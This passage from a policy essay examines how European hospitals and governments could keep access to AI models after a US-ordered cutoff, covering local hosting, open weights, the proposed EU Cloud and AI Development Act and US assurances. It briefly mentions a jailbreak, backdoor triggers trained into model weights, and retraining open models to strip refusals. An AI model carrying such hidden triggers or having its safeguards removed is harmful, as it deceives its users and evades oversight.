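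Existing duties to report an outage apply too late. If a shutdown took down an entire cloud service, NIS2 might require AWS to warn a European cybersecurity authority within 24 hours, but by then the hospital would already have lost the model. Withdrawing one model from Bedrock might not count as a reportable outage.

A government may have good reason to keep a shutdown secret until it happens. If a hostile intelligence service is using the model, a leaked warning would give it time to finish its work or copy what it needs. Giving the cybersecurity agencies of the most affected countries an hour's confidential notice would carry less risk, and would let hospitals switch to their fallback. There was time for that in June, since officials talked to Anthropic for hours before they sent the letter.

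## Can local hosting, local ownership or open weights move control?

Since no country can count on a warning before a foreign model stops working, many governments want parts of the service to be local. They can require local servers, local staff, a local owner or a local copy of the weights, and some would like every supplier to be local. Each of these measures gives a country different powers, and a country can pay for several of them and still lose the model within hours.

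### Five remedies

| Remedy | What moves | What still depends on another country |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the country | Local police and courts can reach the machines and the records stored on them | The foreign operator can still monitor use, cut off access, restore old versions and stop the model |
| Local staff and customer-held keys | Day-to-day monitoring, and stored records that only the customer can decrypt | The parent company's orders, the developer's licence, updates |
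| Local owner of the operator | Monitoring, stored records and the decision whether to obey a foreign cutoff order | The developer's licence, updates, chips, and the weights if they are elsewhere |
| Weights held locally | Cutoff, stopping the local copy, and rollback if somebody keeps the old version | New versions and chips; for closed weights, also the licence and perhaps the decryption key |
| Control of the whole supply chain | All five powers, over the country's own copies | Very little, but no country has achieved this |

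Local servers did not keep Fable 5 available in June, when AWS withdrew the model from every region, including Stockholm. American companies now sell sovereign clouds, whose local staff and locally held encryption keys make a cutoff slower and stored records harder to read, but the American parent still owns the company that employs the staff.

The effect of local ownership depends on where the weights are. Suppose a company in Munich with no American shareholders or offices sells Claude to the German hospital. If it only forwards requests to Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can still read them and cut them off. If it runs the weights on its own machines, it keeps the logs, and on 12 June it would have had to decide for itself whether to stop the service. It might well have stopped, because the Commerce Department can blacklist a foreign company that breaks US export rules.

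No country controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories for its best chips, and those factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But a chip shortage does harm much more slowly than a cutoff of service. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If that is right, a European data centre could keep running on its existing chips during an American embargo, and problems would develop over months and years as machines failed or demand grew.

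### The Commission's four assurance levels

The EU's main attempt to write such remedies into law is the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 3 June, nine days before the Fable 5 shutdown. It would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and tell public bodies which level to buy. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, traces the idea to national schemes, notably France's SecNumCloud, which limits foreign shareholdings in certified cloud companies.

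The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Foreign ownership | Staff | Software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | May get support from outside the EU, with safeguards | Must meet current cybersecurity standards | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed, if the provider shows that its owner can't disrupt the service or reach customer data | In the EU; citizens if the customer requires it | Foreign components allowed, with remote tampering blocked and a plan for replacing them | An independent auditor |
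| 3 | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens | As at level 2 | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Forbidden | EU citizens | No foreign country or company may control how a component develops | An independent auditor |

An American provider could in theory reach level 2. But it would have to show that it had prevented any "possibility of disruption" by its owner or a foreign government, and that its owner couldn't make it comply with foreign sanctions that EU law doesn't accept. After June, it is hard to see how AWS could show that for a model Anthropic can ask it to withdraw. The Commission writes that the special versions American companies have launched for Europe "do not address the core sovereignty issues". An auditor who agreed would fail most of them at level 2, though a loose reading of "prevented" might let them all pass.

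The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, though auditors would still check where the servers are located. A level 4 service could therefore run entirely on Nvidia chips.

The criteria also don't mention model weights. They cover "software", which EU law defines as computer code, and weights are numbers that code loads. If weights count as software, Claude fails level 4 wherever it runs, because Anthropic controls its development. Alibaba's Qwen would probably fail too, even though anyone can download it. If weights don't count, a European company could offer Claude at level 4 even though it could lose its licence to the model the next day. Parliament and the member states should decide whether weights count as software before anyone relies on the levels for AI.

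Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Each member state would also identify activities that help preserve public order, in health and other sectors, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. Either rule might apply to a municipal hospital in Germany, but neither would initially apply to a private one. The Commission could later require private operators in critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital-security companies, wants operators in those sectors to use level 3 or 4.

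The rule has a large exception for AI. A public body may buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. A hospital that needed the strongest available model would have a good case for using it, so the rule may apply least where dependence is greatest. However, customers could claim compensation from a recognised provider that broke its obligations, whereas the hospital has almost no such claim under the standard contracts.

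The Act isn't law yet, and no cloud service has an assurance level today. In November, lawmakers were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) still listed the Act as legislation in progress on 18 November. Once it entered into force, member states would have a year to complete their first risk assessments, and public bodies could then take up to 12 more months to move.

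### The SEAL levels

Some cloud services already have a similarly numbered Commission rating from a different scheme. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out how the Commission judged bids when it bought cloud services for the EU's own institutions. It gives each bid a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), from SEAL-0, meaning exclusive foreign control, to SEAL-4, meaning complete EU control with no critical foreign dependence. The Commission rejected bids below its minimum level and ranked the rest by a separate score based on 48 criteria, as it explained in *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). It used both the minimum and the score in the €180 million tender of April 2026.

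A SEAL rating would not earn a provider recognition under the proposed Act, and the two scales measure different things. The SEAL score depends partly on where hardware comes from and how far AI models are developed, trained and hosted under EU control. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score, more than any other objective. A European cloud running Claude on Nvidia chips would be very unlikely to reach SEAL-4, but it might reach level 4 under the Act if model weights don't count as software.

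### Does the owner matter?

The Commission supports ownership rules because an American-owned provider has to obey an American order whatever it has promised its customers, and a provider with a different owner may not have to. Europe can also adopt such rules without Washington's agreement. Market concentration is a further reason. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, so one decision abroad could interrupt many public services at once.

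Chavez replies that ownership is the wrong target because "the switch follows American inputs". A European-owned cloud may still need American chips, software, models and updates. Access to data depends on whether an American company can reach it. Chavez expects Europe to spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, and to risk falling behind in the meantime.

This is correct for hosted models. If the hospital had moved its files from AWS to a German cloud but kept calling Claude over the internet, the June letter would still have stopped it from using Claude.

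The objection is weaker for short disputes, though, because a hosted model can disappear within hours, while missing software updates do their damage over months, as attackers find new flaws. Fable 5 was off Bedrock for about 18 days. An operator in Munich with its own copy of the weights could probably have kept the letters going that long on old software and old chips, if it was willing to defy the order. Partial protection therefore helps a good deal if most disputes are short, but rather little if the US government intends to keep an ally off American technology for years.

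Under Chavez's test, European ownership also protects data in more cases than the argument accounts for. If no American company can reach the Munich operator's logs, the FBI has no one in the United States to serve with a warrant and would normally have to ask Germany for them. That protection weakens if the operator opens an American office. OVH's presence in Canada weakened its protection there in the same way.

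*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) gives another reason to think the fears are overblown. It argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do so than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. This makes deliberate coercion seem less likely, but Reiners also describes the June order as a knee-jerk response to a jailbreak, and the hospital would have lost the model whatever the motive.

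Critics attack the Act from both sides. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the case of an American trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, conclude instead that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. Both complaints could prove justified if the audits burden American companies and the exceptions let public bodies keep buying from them.

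### Running an open-weight model at home

An open-weight model is the most direct way to give the hospital the last three powers. Once the file is on the hospital's own servers, no foreign order can recall it. The hospital can keep last year's version and go back to it, and nobody outside needs to see or hold a copy of the prompts.

Running an open model locally requires suitable machines. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, nearly all the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand euros. A smaller model would be good enough to write many letters. A regional hospital might do better to pay a European cloud company to run an open model. That company could cut the hospital off, but the hospital could switch to another company and keep the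 same model.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. Reiners calls them comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. Elly Rostoum, writing for the American think tank CEPA soon after the June controls ended, expected Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months. A lag of some months hardly matters for discharge letters, but it could matter a great deal to a team that has to find the flaws in its own network before an attacker with a newer model does. November's restrictions on renting American chips to Chinese companies may widen the gap.

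The hospital would still depend on the model's developer for new versions, and the developers of Qwen and Kimi are Chinese companies subject to Chinese export law. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and using one of those would avoid depending on a Chinese company. The hospital also cannot inspect weights the way an auditor inspects source code, so the Act's code audits would be unlikely to find a trigger that a developer had trained into a model, such as the date trigger that researchers planted in 2024.

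Open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released, which protects the hospital but also keeps dangerous models available. Anthropic could respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak by adding a new classifier for every user. If somebody found a way to make a popular open model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, its developer could publish a safer version, but anyone who wanted the old one would keep it. People with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, for far less than the original training cost.

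Monitoring is up to whoever runs the copy. This suits a hospital that wants to keep patient records private, but AWS would no longer notice if an employee misused the model. A criminal gang that runs its own copy will not monitor itself, and it no longer needs to steal a hospital's key to use the model.

Whoever holds a copy of an open model gets most of the benefit, but much of the risk falls on other people. A health ministry can reasonably have its hospitals keep a tested open model for emergencies, because the weights are already public and one more copy adds almost no danger. It is harder to decide whether a developer should publish the weights of its next, stronger model, and a hospital's need for a reliable way to produce letters is a weak reason to do so.

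### Binding the American government instead

If ownership and location can't remove American power over American models, allies could ask Washington to limit how it uses that power. The closest existing examples come from the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement that set rules for handling American technology. The later US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership made similar arrangements between the two governments, with security standards, audits and joint oversight.

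Chavez points out that these terms mostly protect the United States by keeping its technology from banned users. The Trump administration has also promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it follows the security terms, and officials called this promise "ironclad" in the spring. But the promise covers only chips, so an Emirati company using Fable 5 would still have lost access to it in June like everyone else.

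Chavez proposes broader limits for allies and trusted partners that accept security duties in return. These limits would have changed some parts of the June episode more than others.

| Proposed limit | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A cutoff only on narrow grounds, such as evading sanctions, stealing weights or a serious security breach | An argument over whether one jailbreak is a serious breach |
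| Notice and time to fix the problem, except in a real emergency | Perhaps time to train the new classifier first, but officials would probably have declared an emergency |
| The government names its legal authority | Little, since the letter cited two provisions |
| The government justifies the breadth of an order and picks the narrowest workable one | A ban on every foreigner would have been very hard to defend |
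| Essential public services keep running | A hospital could have kept using the model for letters |

American investigators would normally go first to the foreign government body or hospital whose records they wanted, and give it a chance to object. The administration could test these terms in the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to sales of American AI abroad.

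The administration shows little sign of wanting to be bound. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington in the summer to sign a declaration on supply chains. According to Reiners, his first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and the EU didn't get even an informal promise. The trusted-partner scheme that leaders discussed at the G7 would at best have restored access for organisations Washington had already vetted. Vetting a model in advance doesn't bind anyone either. According to Rostoum, the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

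### What would make a promise hard to revoke?

A president can cancel a predecessor's orders in a day, as President Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The power to cut allies off rests on permanent statutes, so Chavez wants the limits in a statute too. A statute would help only if somebody could enforce it. The usual law for challenging agencies doesn't cover export controls, so foreign customers would need a right to sue and a judge able to act within days. A review board would be a poor substitute if the president could dismiss its members, a concern Chavez bases on the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress would also be tempted to add a national security exception, and a broad one would have covered the June letter.

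Even a good statute might not satisfy the EU's proposed Act, because it would limit the US government's power over providers without removing it. To approve American-owned clouds for level 3, the Commission would have to find that the United States has "no measures in place" to make a provider disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that EU law doesn't accept. Chavez argues that if American services with binding assurances still couldn't qualify, the levels would be industrial policy rather than a test of trust. That argument seems too quick, because a government can sensibly treat a supplier that promises not to cut it off differently from one that can't cut it off. Still, the Act's preamble sets a softer test, "specific safeguards" in the foreign country, and lawmakers could amend the article to match.

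A government is also more likely to keep a promise when breaking it would harm its own interests. Chavez thinks the United States would suffer consequences if it went back on its repeated public assurances to the UAE. Europe could give the United States more to lose by linking access to American models with something the United States needs, such as ASML's machines. France lifted its objection to the supply-chain declaration only after informal guarantees that the EU wouldn't have to copy American controls on those machines. A threat to withhold the machines would have to be believable, and carrying it out would hurt ASML and slow the production of chips that Europe also buys.

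The firmest precedent is a technical change to GPS. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal on purpose. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building its next satellites without the ability to do so. Europe had already started building its own satellite system, Galileo, and carried on after the commitment. A comparable promise for AI would let an ally's operator hold a copy of the weights that runs without a key or permission from America. The US government would have to license the export and the developer would have to accept a greater risk of theft, so both would probably agree only for a few well-guarded sites.
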